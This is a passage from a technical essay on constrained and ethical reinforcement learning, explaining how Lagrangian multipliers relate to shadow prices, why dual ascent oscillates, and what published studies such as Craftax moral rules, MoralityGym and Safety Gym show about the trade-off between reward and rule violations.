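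They prove that such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. An unethical policy can earn only a limited amount of extra task reward, and it earns less of the ethical rewards, so a large enough weight makes it worse than an ethical one. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies to rule out, and the largest weight needed for any of them is enough for all. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives a similar result for agents with a single ethical reward.

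To find the weight, the algorithm first computes the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for some weight. It then selects from these the policies with the highest ethical rewards. Finally, it solves for the weights at which these policies beat all the others from every state.

Their example is a game in which garbage blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can throw the garbage at another agent, which costs 10 ethical points, or push it into a bin, which earns 10. Three policies are best for some weight:

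| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The bin adds only 2.4 to the ethical value, presumably because discounting shrinks later rewards. The weight has to exceed 0.7, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose 0.71. Dargasz notes that the aim is to use the smallest weight that still gives the guarantee, to interfere with learning as little as possible.

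In the same table, going from the first policy to the last lowers task value by 4.08 and gains 12.4 ethical points, an average loss of 0.33 per point. The sufficient weight is more than twice as large, because each of the last 2.4 points lowers task value by 0.7. A weight just above 0.24 would stop the agent from throwing garbage at its neighbour. This change reduces task value more than the further step of using the bin does, by 2.40 compared with 1.68, but it gains 10 ethical points instead of 2.4, so a lower weight is enough.

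This method suits a rule that the agent must follow as fully as possible. At a positive budget such as 0.5, no fixed price per violation singles out the delivery robot's correct mixture of routes, but a penalty on the excess alone can do so:

J_R − κ·max(0, J_C − d)

If κ is 7, mixing routes A and B equally scores 13, with no penalty, while always taking route B scores 16 − 3.5 = 12.5. The equal mixture is now the single best policy. But the penalty depends on the average over all trips, so designers cannot add it to the reward as a fixed amount for each violation.

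*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formally connects the penalty weight κ to the marginal price, for the smaller optimisation problem that the algorithm solves at each training update. If κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) uses a similar theorem for a related algorithm. The robot needs κ to be slightly above 6, because at exactly 6, always taking route B also scores 13, although it exceeds the budget.

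The sharp corner in the penalty at J_C = d is essential. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as one on the square of the excess, generally matches the constraint only as its weight grows without limit. With a penalty of ρ(J_C − 0.5)² on any excess, the robot's best policy results in 0.5 + 3/ρ violations per trip for ρ ≥ 6, which is 0.6 when ρ is 30 and 0.51 when ρ is 300. Setting an enormous weight to be safe can make the training signal noisier and the agent overly cautious.

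### Three dilemmas in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured total and marginal losses in a much richer environment. Craftax is a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and acquires better tools while staying alive. They added three moral rules:

- No Killing: the agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, although they are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
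- Sustainability: the agent must not harvest more than 8 units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- Proportional Force: the agent must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

The study compared four training methods. The first subtracted 10 points per violation, and in some versions ended the episode after one violation or after four. The second multiplied the 10-point penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10. The third, the Lagrangian method, used dual ascent with budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode. The fourth scored each episode as a whole and gave almost no credit for game reward once the episode exceeded its own violation limit. Including control experiments, the study had 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per setting.

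An agent trained without any moral rule earned about 37 points and killed harmless creatures in 95% of episodes. Under strict compliance with the No Killing rule, all the methods scored between 30.9 and 31.9 points, a loss of about 16%. Poor training could cause such a loss, as could the rule itself. Singh and colleagues attribute it to the rule, and the similar scores from such different methods support them.

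In their results for No Killing, the price also rises as the rule tightens. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the drop in return from the row above divided by the drop in violations per 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Return | Violations per 1,000 steps | Loss per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral rule | 37.1 | 7.3 | |
| Penalty of 1 per violation | 35.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Lagrangian, budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
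| Penalty of 10 per violation | 31.8 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

The average over the whole range is about 0.7, so reward fell more than twice as fast as average in the final stretch towards full compliance. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three runs per setting, but the pattern is what we would expect from a concave frontier.

Singh and colleagues estimate the marginal return of a violation at about 2.5 points in No Killing and about 1.1 in Sustainability. The No Killing figure is best read as a typical value, since the slope varies along the frontier. The Lagrangian agent killed about half a creature per episode, and eliminating those kills reduced reward by a further 2.5 points, or roughly 5 per kill. The figures still explain some of the agents' behaviour. A penalty of 1 per kill is well below the return of 2.5, and the agent given that penalty still killed in 76% of episodes.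 The per-episode method also subtracted 1 point for each violation within its limit. In Sustainability this nearly cancelled the gain of 1.1, and the agent committed few of the violations it was allowed.

In No Killing, the multiplier rose only when the budget was tighter than the number of violations the agent would have committed without it. For looser budgets it stayed near zero, in line with complementary slackness. Proportional Force hardly constrained the agent, because even without the rule it killed distant creatures only about 14 times per million steps. One version of the per-episode method lost about 1.5 points under this rule, with no gain in safety. That version had learned its scoring rule from example episodes that never contained more than one violation, and it sometimes scored three violations as better than one. The loss came from this training mistake rather than from Proportional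 Force itself, whose shadow price was practically zero.

### A price on averages

The four methods had indistinguishable average returns and average violations, but they differed in how violations were spread across episodes. Singh and colleagues compared the worst tenth of episodes from each of three No Killing agents with similar returns.

| Agent | Return | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth |
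|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode limit of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Penalty of 1 per violation | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

A multiplier cannot control this spread directly, because the term λJ_C depends only on the expected number of violations. The agent receives the same total penalty for two kills in one episode as for one kill in each of two episodes. To penalize the second kill more than the first, the training objective has to depend on what has already happened in the episode. Singh and colleagues tested whether seeing the running totals was enough by giving them to an agent with an ordinary weighted penalty. Its results stayed close to those of other weighted agents, so the difference came from the objective.

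Singh and colleagues consider the comparison generous to the penalty agent because that agent has the highest return, but it also killed nearly twice as often as the other two, so part of its longer tail reflects more violations. The Lagrangian agent is the fairer comparison, and the difference there is small but statistically clear. In Sustainability the difference was much larger, with 3.73 violations in the worst tenth for the Lagrangian agent and 1.14 for the per-episode agent. That result is weaker evidence because the per-episode agent made little use of its limit and one training run collapsed.

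Singh and colleagues argue that ethics should not target averages, because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. The per-episode agent committed 1.7 violations per 1,000 steps, against 1.6 for the Lagrangian agent, but distributed them more evenly across episodes. That is a moral improvement only if two harms in one episode are worse than one harm in each of two. They might be if the same person suffers both, or if several harms together add up to a disaster. If each harm has a different victim and counts equally, the average captures what matters and a single price is adequate.

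### Lagrangian training on trolley problems

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a Lagrangian agent on explicit moral dilemmas, with poor results. The benchmark contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it or pushes a bystander into its path. Each test ranks a list of norms, such as avoiding direct harm to humans before minimising the number of humans harmed. Each norm has a weight, chosen so that a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs everything below it. With two norms and the default settings, the weights are 200 and 1. The designers therefore fix the exchange rate between norms in advance, and the multiplier sets only the rate between the combined violations and task reward.

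Rosen and colleagues report scores between 0 and 1 for 14 combinations of norms and scenarios. These are the averages:

| Agent | Average moral score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 0.91 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.74 |
| Random actions | 0.45 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.25 |
| PPO on task reward alone | 0.23 |

The fixed penalty performed best in all 14 cases. The multiplier did worse than random actions in 13 and clearly improved on plain PPO in only four, all scenarios where the agent could sacrifice itself.

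The extended version of *MoralityGym* reports a fixed penalty weight of 50 and a multiplier that started at 0.001 and had to grow during training. The violation limit was zero, which may be impossible to meet in many of the dilemmas. In one of them, doing nothing kills five people, pulling a lever kills three and pushing a bystander kills one. If every death counts as a cost, no policy reaches zero and no finite multiplier is optimal. Dual ascent should then keep raising λ, and the agent should increasingly focus on reducing harm, as it does under a large fixed penalty. The scores suggest that this did not happen. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the fixed-penalty and multiplier agents came from different software libraries. But Constrained Policy Optimization, which used the same library and zero limit as the multiplier agent, scored almost three times as high. The multiplier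 agent's low score is therefore most likely due to the way it learned its multiplier.

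## When a learned multiplier equals the shadow price

A training log records the values of λ that dual ascent produced, while the shadow price is a property of the best policy at a given budget. For the two to agree, some policy must be able to meet the budget, since otherwise λ keeps rising. The budget must also have a single optimal multiplier, and the training code must apply λ in the same units the designers use for reward and violations. The agent must be able to carry out the policies that the theory assumes, and training must get close to the optimum.

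### Units of reward and violation

Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise the delivery robot's shadow price at a budget of 0.5 from 6 to 60, without changing its best policy. But the update rule would still add the same amount to λ per excess violation, so λ would take ten times as many updates to climb from zero to its new value. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that designers who rescale the rewards must also rescale λ's starting value and all its step sizes for training to run the same way.

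Their remedy is to multiply the violation term by a factor β, which the algorithm recalculates at every update. The gradient of the return, ∇J_R, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the return fastest, and its length measures how fast. The gradient of the violation cost, ∇J_C, does the same for violations. The factor is the ratio of the two lengths:

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

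The policy then moves in the direction ∇J_R − λβ∇J_C, so reward and violations have equal influence when λ is 1. Training trades reward against violations at a rate of λβ, not λ. Stooke and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without β, the three multipliers differed by factors of nearly ten and the learning curves varied sharply. With β, the curves were almost identical.

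After this scaling, λ no longer measures the shadow price. Take a policy with smoothly adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, that is the best one within a binding budget. Its two gradients point the same way, with ∇J_R = s∇J_C, where s is the shadow price. The ratio of their lengths is therefore s, so β equals the shadow price and λ equals 1, however much reward the policy gives up to follow the rule. Stooke and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method encourages an optimal λ of 1, because this suggests a natural starting value. But two systems whose multipliers both settle near 1 may be giving up very different amounts of reward for each violation they avoid.

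Another rescaling from the same paper preserves the exchange rate. It divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps a large multiplier from causing excessively large changes to the policy. At λ = 6, reward gets a weight of 1/7 and violations get 6/7, so the ratio is still 6.

Software libraries add their own conversions. Most training algorithms use advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. OmniSafe, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, can optionally divide the reward advantages by their standard deviation while shifting the cost advantages to average zero without rescaling them. If the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 4, a logged λ of 1.5 is then a rate of 6 units of reward per unit of cost. Another library, FSRL, can divide both reward and cost advantages by their own standard deviations, separately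 for each batch of experience.

It also matters whether the code standardises reward and violations before or after combining them. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) study a method that samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one relative to the group. If the code combines reward and violations and then divides the total by its standard deviation, raising one multiplier also rescales the reward term and every other constraint term. They therefore standardise each part before combining them, which improved compliance in a grid world, simulated driving and a mathematics task. They acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The order they reject is better for reading off a price, because dividing the whole sum by one number leaves the exchange rate within a group unchanged.

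The table shows how to recover the rate from a log. Here σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages.

| What the training code does | Reward per violation |
|---|---|
| Uses J_R − λJ_C, with or without dividing by 1 + λ | λ |
| Logs the share u = λ/(1 + λ) | u/(1 − u) |
| Scales violations by the gradient ratio | λβ |
| Standardises reward only | λσ_R |
| Standardises reward and violations separately | λσ_R/σ_C |
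| Does the same, with a weight λ_R on reward | λσ_R/(λ_Rσ_C) |

OmniSafe's version of PPO with a multiplier logs λ itself and divides the objective by 1 + λ, so the first row applies if standardisation is off and the fourth applies if rewards are standardised. The conversion factors change from update to update, so an engineer should multiply each λ by the factor from the same update and average the products over the final stretch of training. If nobody logged the factors, an engineer can estimate them by running the saved policy for more episodes.

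Discounting can also make the multiplier differ from the shadow price. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, λ responds to the undiscounted number of violations per episode, while the policy learns from discounted totals. Suppose a violation now brings 10 points a hundred steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, those points are worth about 3.7 to the learner, so a multiplier of 4 is enough to deter the violation. The shadow price calculated from undiscounted totals would be 10.

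### Budgets with several optimal multipliers

Even in the right units, λ may have no single correct value. If the delivery robot's budget is exactly 1, route B is best at any λ between 3 and 6. Its Lagrangian value is 16, which equals V(1), so every λ in that range is optimal.

The frontier has a corner at the robot's budget, so loosening the budget by 0.1 raises the return by 0.3, while tightening it by 0.1 lowers the return by 0.6. The final value of λ depends on where it started. If λ starts at zero, the robot takes route C and exceeds its budget until λ passes 3. It then switches to B, which uses the budget exactly, and λ stops changing. If λ starts at 10, the robot takes route A, and λ falls until it drops below 6 and the robot switches to B. Two teams with identical robots, rules and budgets could therefore report prices that differ by a factor of two, and both prices would be optimal.

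*Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026), which studies how much capacity to place at each of several posts, states the usual condition for reading multipliers as derivatives. Both the optimal plan and the optimal multipliers must be unique near the point in question. Unique multipliers are enough for the value of extra capacity. The paper's formula for travel delays also requires a unique plan, because the harm from a delay depends on how much traffic the plan sends along the delayed route.

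Corners are easy to locate when there are finitely many states and actions. Rawat notes that with K constraints, some optimal policy mixes at most K + 1 deterministic policies. With a single rule, a mixture of at most two is enough, and the frontier between them is a straight line. Its slope can change only where the budget equals the violation cost of a deterministic policy. In a large environment, these corners usually lie close together and the slopes on either side differ little. The ambiguity matters more in small problems with round budgets, such as one violation per trip.

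### Policies that the agent cannot carry out

Suppose the delivery robot's operators forbid it from randomising, perhaps so they can explain every trip. At a budget of 0.5 it must always take route A, and its best return is 10. The lowest bound from the Lagrangian is still 13, at λ = 6, because the bound at each λ depends only on the best single route. The duality gap is therefore 3, and the multiplier is the slope of a frontier that this robot cannot reach.

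The robot's own frontier rises in steps, staying at 10 for budgets below 1, then jumping to 16 at a budget of 1 and to 19 at a budget of 2. Loosening the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 gains nothing, although a price of 6 implies a gain of 0.6. Loosening it from 0.5 to 1 gains 6 points, twice what the price implies. If the gap were zero, λ could never understate the benefit of a looser budget.

A neural network can also fall short of the policies in the theory, and Paternain and colleagues put a bound on the loss. They assume that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters comes close to it. In every state, the differences between the two sets of action probabilities must add up to at most ε. If D is the lowest Lagrangian bound for network policies, then:

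V(d) ≥ D ≥ V(d) − (B_R + λ_ε B_C) × ε/(1 − γ)

Here B_R and B_C are the largest possible reward and cost in a single step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. The division by 1 − γ accounts for small errors in each action, which add up over time and lead the agent to different states. Suppose ε is 0.01, γ is 0.99, rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, and λ_ε is 6. The loss is then at most 7, out of a highest conceivable return of 100.

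This bound limits the error in the return but not the error in its slope. Two frontiers can stay within 7 points of each other while one rises smoothly and the other in steps. The bound also relies on a demanding assumption. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A network that chooses its direction from a single bell curve cannot represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, because the mean of the two directions leads straight at the obstacle.

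They also measured the effect of a coarse policy in their grid world with two bridges. When they made the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, the duality gap grew with the size of the groups. With the largest groups, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

### Incomplete training and noisy counts

Training improves the policy only a little between updates to λ, so λ responds to violations by a policy that has not yet adapted to the current λ. Stooke and colleagues note that λ can therefore move away from its optimal value even if it starts there. An untrained delivery robot that starts with the correct λ of 6 but still takes route C on most trips will push λ well above 6 before it learns to avoid that route. The usual convergence proofs deal with this by assuming that λ changes much more slowly than the policy.

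The violation counts are also estimates. If the robot mixes routes A and B equally and the algorithm measures 100 trips per update, the measured average is typically off by about 0.05. With a step size η of 0.5, this error moves λ by about 0.025 in a random direction at each update. The errors add up until λ has drifted far enough to change the robot's behaviour.

Paternain and colleagues prove that dual ascent still gets close to the right value when policy training is imperfect. The remaining error depends on η, on how well the network can represent policies, and on how far each trained policy falls short of the best one for its λ. A smaller η reduces the error but requires more updates.

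However, the guarantee applies to the Lagrangian bound g(λ) and constrains λ much less. For the delivery robot at a budget of 0.5, the lowest bound is 13, but every λ from 4 to 8 gives a bound of 14 or less. A training run can therefore come within 8% of the lowest bound while its λ differs from the shadow price by a third.

### Measured frontiers in eight tasks

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped the relation between multipliers, return and cost by brute force. The March 2026 revision covers eight simulated tasks. In four, a small robot must drive in circles, reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, jointed robots must move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit.

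For each task, they trained PPO agents at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They also tested three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task. The first fixed λ at the value the earlier runs suggested for that limit, the second used dual ascent, and the third used dual ascent plus a term that reacts to the current excess over the limit. With ten random seeds per setting, there were 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

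The slope of the resulting frontiers, which plot return against cost, can vary within a single task. In one task, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and slowly after that. In another, the slope hardly changes. A third frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Spoor and colleagues conclude that how restrictive a safety requirement is depends on the slope as well as the chosen limit. They recommend testing algorithms at several limits per task, including one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter.

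A true frontier is concave, so the frontier that becomes steep again cannot be the true one. In two tasks the measured return falls slightly in places as the allowed cost rises, which Spoor and colleagues think may result from smoothing over highly variable runs. The curves show what PPO learned, and a different algorithm can give different slopes. In a preliminary comparison on the circle task, the SAC algorithm produced a frontier with a different shape and a less favourable trade-off than PPO's.

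The multiplier chosen for a cost limit of 25 was the λ at which the smoothed cost curve crossed 25. In the circle task this was 0.8, but agents trained with it had an average cost of only 4.75. They were still near the measured frontier, but at a much stricter point than intended. The delivery robot shows how this can happen, because its violations drop from one per trip to none as λ rises past 6. Where a frontier is nearly straight, a wide range of costs has almost the same price, so setting the price does little to determine the cost.

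The study's first version, which covered four of the tasks, contains another sign of incomplete optimisation. In two tasks, dual ascent outperformed the supposedly optimal fixed multiplier, which should not happen if training at a fixed multiplier finds the best policy. Spoor and colleagues attribute the result to the very different paths that learning takes under the two methods.

Their multipliers are not frontier slopes, because all the runs in the revised version used gradient-ratio scaling. The published numbers confirm this. In the button task, the multipliers chosen for limits of 25 and 10 were 4.33 and 7.95. If 4.33 were the shadow price at a limit of 25, tightening the limit to 10 would reduce the return by at least 4.33 × 15 = 65 points, but the returns plotted for that task range only from about 0 to 30. Spoor and colleagues also found that frontiers were generally steeper in the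 speed-limit tasks than in the navigation tasks, which they attribute to the different scales of return and cost. Yet at a limit of 25, the multipliers ranged from 1.11 to 1.7 in the speed-limit tasks and from 0.73 to 4.33 in the navigation tasks.

If training had followed exact gradients to the best policy, all the chosen multipliers would have been 1. Across both limits, they ranged from 0.07 to 7.95. Noise is a likely reason, since random errors lengthen an estimated gradient and so distort β. Calculating the shadow price from these multipliers would require the value of β near the end of each run. The plotted frontiers are a better source because their slopes are already in units of return per unit of cost.

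### One multiplier for each state

An agent can stay within a budget on an average and still be unsafe in some situations, so some engineers require safety from every state in which the agent might start. Each state then has its own constraint and its own multiplier. Since positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many multipliers, and a neural network has to learn a function λ(x) that gives the multiplier for any state x. Earlier methods trained this network by dual ascent. Changing the multiplier at one state also changed it at neighbouring states, which made the oscillations of dual ascent worse.

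Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a steadier method called ALaM. It adds a penalty on the square of each violation, which takes effect at once while λ(x) is still adjusting. It also calculates a target for each state and trains the network to match it:

target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

F(x) is the discounted number of violations expected from state x onwards, and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. If λ(x) is 2, ρ is 5 and F(x) is 0.2, the target is 3. A strict rule would require F(x) to be zero, but Zhang and colleagues allowed 0.1 in their experiments to avoid overcautious policies. Across eight simulated tasks, ALaM balanced return and safety better than the methods they compared it with, and trained more stably.

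They also prove that λ(x) converges to an optimal multiplier, one of possibly many. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function it needs to and that the return is concave in the policy itself. The second assumption is generally false, as the example of the robot at two junctions showed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual way around this, through visit frequencies, is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

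Zhang and colleagues describe the learned multipliers as well calibrated, based on colour maps of λ(x) at different positions and speeds in two tasks. In the goal-reaching task, ALaM clearly separated obstacles from safe areas. As the agent sped up, the multipliers rose around the obstacles, where it would need more room to brake, and fell inside them, because it would leave sooner. In the circle task, the multipliers were symmetrical when the agent stood still and shifted to the right when it moved right. An earlier method's network classified almost everywhere as dangerous at high speed.

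The maps are good evidence that λ(x) follows danger, including at speeds the agent rarely reached in training, but they do not show that λ(x) is a shadow price. Doubling every multiplier would leave the pattern unchanged, and a shadow price depends on the reward at stake as well as the danger. If a hazardous spot lies off every high-reward route, the agent loses no reward by avoiding it, so its shadow price is zero, even though a good hazard map should mark it clearly.

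To test whether λ(x) is a shadow price, one could raise the tolerance slightly above 0.1 for every starting state and retrain. If it is, the discounted return should rise by the increase in tolerance times the average of λ(x) over the starting states.

### Checking a price by changing the budget

The same test works for a single multiplier. Engineers retrain the agent at a slightly tighter and a slightly looser budget, and compare the changes in return with the rate they recovered from the log. As the derivation of the shadow price showed, an optimal multiplier lies between the gain per unit on the looser side and the loss per unit on the tighter side. For the delivery robot, changing the budget by 0.1 in each direction gives these results:

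| Case | Loss per unit when tighter | Gain per unit when looser | Learned λ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | λ is the shadow price |
| Budget 1 | 6 | 3 | between 3 and 6 | λ is optimal but not unique |
| Budget 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The rule does not bind |
| Budget 0.5, no randomising | 0 | 0 | about 6 | λ is not a price for this robot |

Real agents often miss their budgets, as those with an average cost of 4.75 did, so the change in return should be divided by the change in measured violations, not the change in budget. The logged rate should be averaged over the end of training, since λ may still be oscillating.

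Noise limits how small the change in budget can be. In Spoor and colleagues' task with a two-legged walker, the standard deviation of the return at a limit of 25 was between 60 and 83 points for all three methods. If returns vary by 70 points from run to run and each budget gets ten runs, the difference between two average returns has a standard error of about 31. With budgets 5 units apart, the slope is then uncertain by about 6 points per unit of cost. With budgets 50 units apart, the uncertainty falls to about 0.6, but the slope averages the price over a wide range and may hide a corner. Budgets 5 units apart would need about 1,000 runs each to reach the same precision.

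Starting every run from the same trained policy should reduce the noise, because agents trained from scratch can settle on quite different behaviour. But the test then measures the shadow price near the behaviour the agent has already learned, and may miss a better policy that only training from scratch would find.

A mismatch can also help locate the fault. If λ differs from the measured slopes by about the same factor at several budgets, the training code probably applies λ in different units. If the measured return falls as the budget loosens, or rises at an increasing rate, the agent has not reached its true frontier. It needs more training or a more flexible policy before any multiplier can serve as a shadow price.

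## Oscillating multipliers and the moral weight of a trained policy

Even with the right units and a single optimal multiplier, dual ascent may never converge to that value. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, λ and the policy can oscillate together. When this happens, engineers will read different exchange rates from λ at different points in training, and the robot's behavior will depend on when they stop.

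### Why λ lags behind behaviour

At every update, dual ascent adds η times the latest excess to λ. As long as λ stays above zero, its value after k updates is therefore:

λ_k = λ_0 + η × the sum of all past values of (J_C − d)

Control engineers call this integral control, because the controller responds to the running total of past errors. Stooke and colleagues used this view to explain the oscillations. λ rises while violations exceed the budget, so it peaks just as they fall back to the budget. The high λ then pushes violations below the budget, and λ begins to fall. It reaches its lowest point when violations have climbed back to the budget, and the low λ lets them exceed it again. In a regular wave, each peak in λ comes a quarter of a cycle after the peak in violations. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag in a simulated four-legged robot learning to press buttons without touching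 hazards.

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, had already described the motion mathematically in the 1980s. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the quantity to minimise (here, minus the return) and g the excess J_C − d. If x and λ change continuously, their speeds, written with a dot, are:

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

Here α is the speed at which λ adjusts. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives:

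ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the budget, and the damping term Aẋ resists motion like friction. Without damping, the system can oscillate forever. The damping matrix A depends on how sharply the return and the violation cost curve as the parameters change. Platt and Barr proved that if A resists motion in every direction, and x and λ stay bounded, the system comes to rest with the constraint satisfied.

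The delivery robot has no damping at all. Suppose it only considers routes A and B and takes B on a share p of its trips. Its return is 10 + 6p and its violation cost is p, both straight lines, so A is zero. If gradient steps adjust p gradually, the equations become:

ṗ = 6 − λ

λ̇ = α(p − 0.5)

If α = 1 and the robot starts at p = 0.9 and λ = 6, the share of trips on which it takes B swings between 90% and 10%, while λ swings between 5.6 and 6.4. Violations are at their highest or lowest when λ equals the shadow price of 6, and exactly on budget when λ is farthest from it.

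Platt and Barr encountered undamped oscillation when they used the method to recover a pattern of ones and zeros from a noisy signal, a task with a linear objective. They stopped it by penalizing the square of the excess, which adds damping. Any penalty strength from 0.02 to 2 worked.

### A training run by hand

Slow learning can cause oscillation, but so can a robot's perfect response to every change in λ. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the best route at the current λ, choosing the one with fewer violations if routes tie. The budget is 0.5, the step size is 1 and λ starts at zero.

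| Round | λ | Best route | Violations per trip | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | C | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | B (tied with C) | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 to 7 | 3.5 to 5 | B | 1 | rises by 0.5 each round |
| 8 | 5.5 | B | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | A (tied with B) | 0 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | B | 1 | 6 |

From round 8 onwards, the robot alternates between B and A while λ alternates between 5.5 and 6. Over any two consecutive rounds, it averages half a violation per trip and earns 13, the same as the best policy. The average since the start of training is slightly worse because it includes the early rounds. The total excess so far equals λ, so after 100 rounds the average is 0.5 + 6/100 = 0.56 violations per trip, and it approaches 0.5 as training continues.

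No single round matches this average. If the engineers stop training and save the policy, the robot will either never force a pedestrian aside or do so on every trip. A smaller step size does not stop the switching. With a step size of 0.1, λ ends up alternating between 5.95 and 6. On a graph, λ would appear to have converged, but the robot would still switch between B and A every round.

### The effective weight of a checkpoint

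A checkpoint is a saved copy of a policy. The effective weight a checkpoint gives to the rule is the range of λ values for which its behaviour would be optimal. The lower end is the most reward the policy could gain per extra violation, and the upper end is the least reward it would lose per avoided violation. A robot that always takes route B could gain 3 by committing a second violation and would lose 6 by avoiding the first, so its effective weight is 3 to 6.

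The multiplier saved alongside a checkpoint can be misleading, because the algorithm updates λ after measuring the policy:

| Checkpoint | Effective weight | λ used to choose the route | λ after the update | Average λ over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 3 to 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Always A | 6 or more | 6 | 5.5 | 5.75 |

The clean robot has the lower last λ, 5.5, which is outside the range of its effective weight. The robot that violates the rule on every trip has the higher one. Someone comparing the two files by their multipliers would wrongly conclude that the violator gives more weight to pedestrians.

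The average λ is the same for both robots, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It is still a useful estimate of the shadow price, the reward lost per unit of tightening the budget at the margin, and here it approaches 6 as the step size shrinks. To describe how a particular checkpoint behaves, we need its effective weight.

A policy can also have exactly one effective weight, or none. An equal mixture of A and B is optimal only at λ = 6. A robot that mixes A and C is not optimal at any λ, because B always beats at least one of them, so its behaviour does not reflect any consistent exchange rate.

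For a neural network, engineers can estimate the range by comparing a checkpoint with others from the same task. In the No Killing results from Craftax, the next looser agent earned 0.7 more points than the Lagrangian agent for each extra unit of violations, and the next stricter agent earned 1.6 fewer points for each unit avoided. Measured against those two agents, the Lagrangian agent's effective weight was therefore roughly 0.7 to 1.6. Comparing it with more policies could narrow the range.

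### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they trained with dual ascent. Their remedy, PID control, is a standard method in industry. The initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × running total of the excess + K_D × latest increase in violations)

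Dual ascent is the special case in which only K_I is positive. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess, and the derivative term raises λ while violations are still increasing, possibly before they reach the budget. It ignores decreases in violations, so it never slows an improvement.

The proportional term adds damping to the equation of motion, and for the delivery robot that adjusts its mixture gradually, the added damping equals K_P. With α = 1 and K_P = 2, this robot settles at an equal mixture of A and B without overshooting. The multiplier λ still settles at 6, because the excess is then zero and λ comes entirely from the running total. But damping cannot make the robot that always picks the single best route settle at the mixture, because no λ makes the mixture its only best choice.

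Raising K_I alone also suppressed the oscillations in a task where the four-legged robot had to reach goals, but it reduced the return. In the button task, Stooke and colleagues traced a similar loss of return to λ swinging between extremes, which made training alternate between ignoring the rule and ignoring the reward. Adding a proportional term to a moderate K_I kept λ fairly steady and let the robot learn from reward at every update. In the goal task, this combination removed most of the oscillation when K_I was above 0.0001 and kept returns high when K_I was below 0.1, so a wide range of values achieved both.

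Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless found PID control hard to apply because it is sensitive to its three settings. The two findings are compatible, since a wide range of K_I can work in one task while the other settings still need adjusting for the next. Their method adds a penalty on the square of the excess, as Platt and Barr did, and strengthens it automatically when violations remain too large. In a task where a simulated car had to reach goals, it earned a reward of 28.1, compared with 15.5 for PID, and both stayed under the cost limit of 25. On a humanoid running task, the two methods were practically equal.

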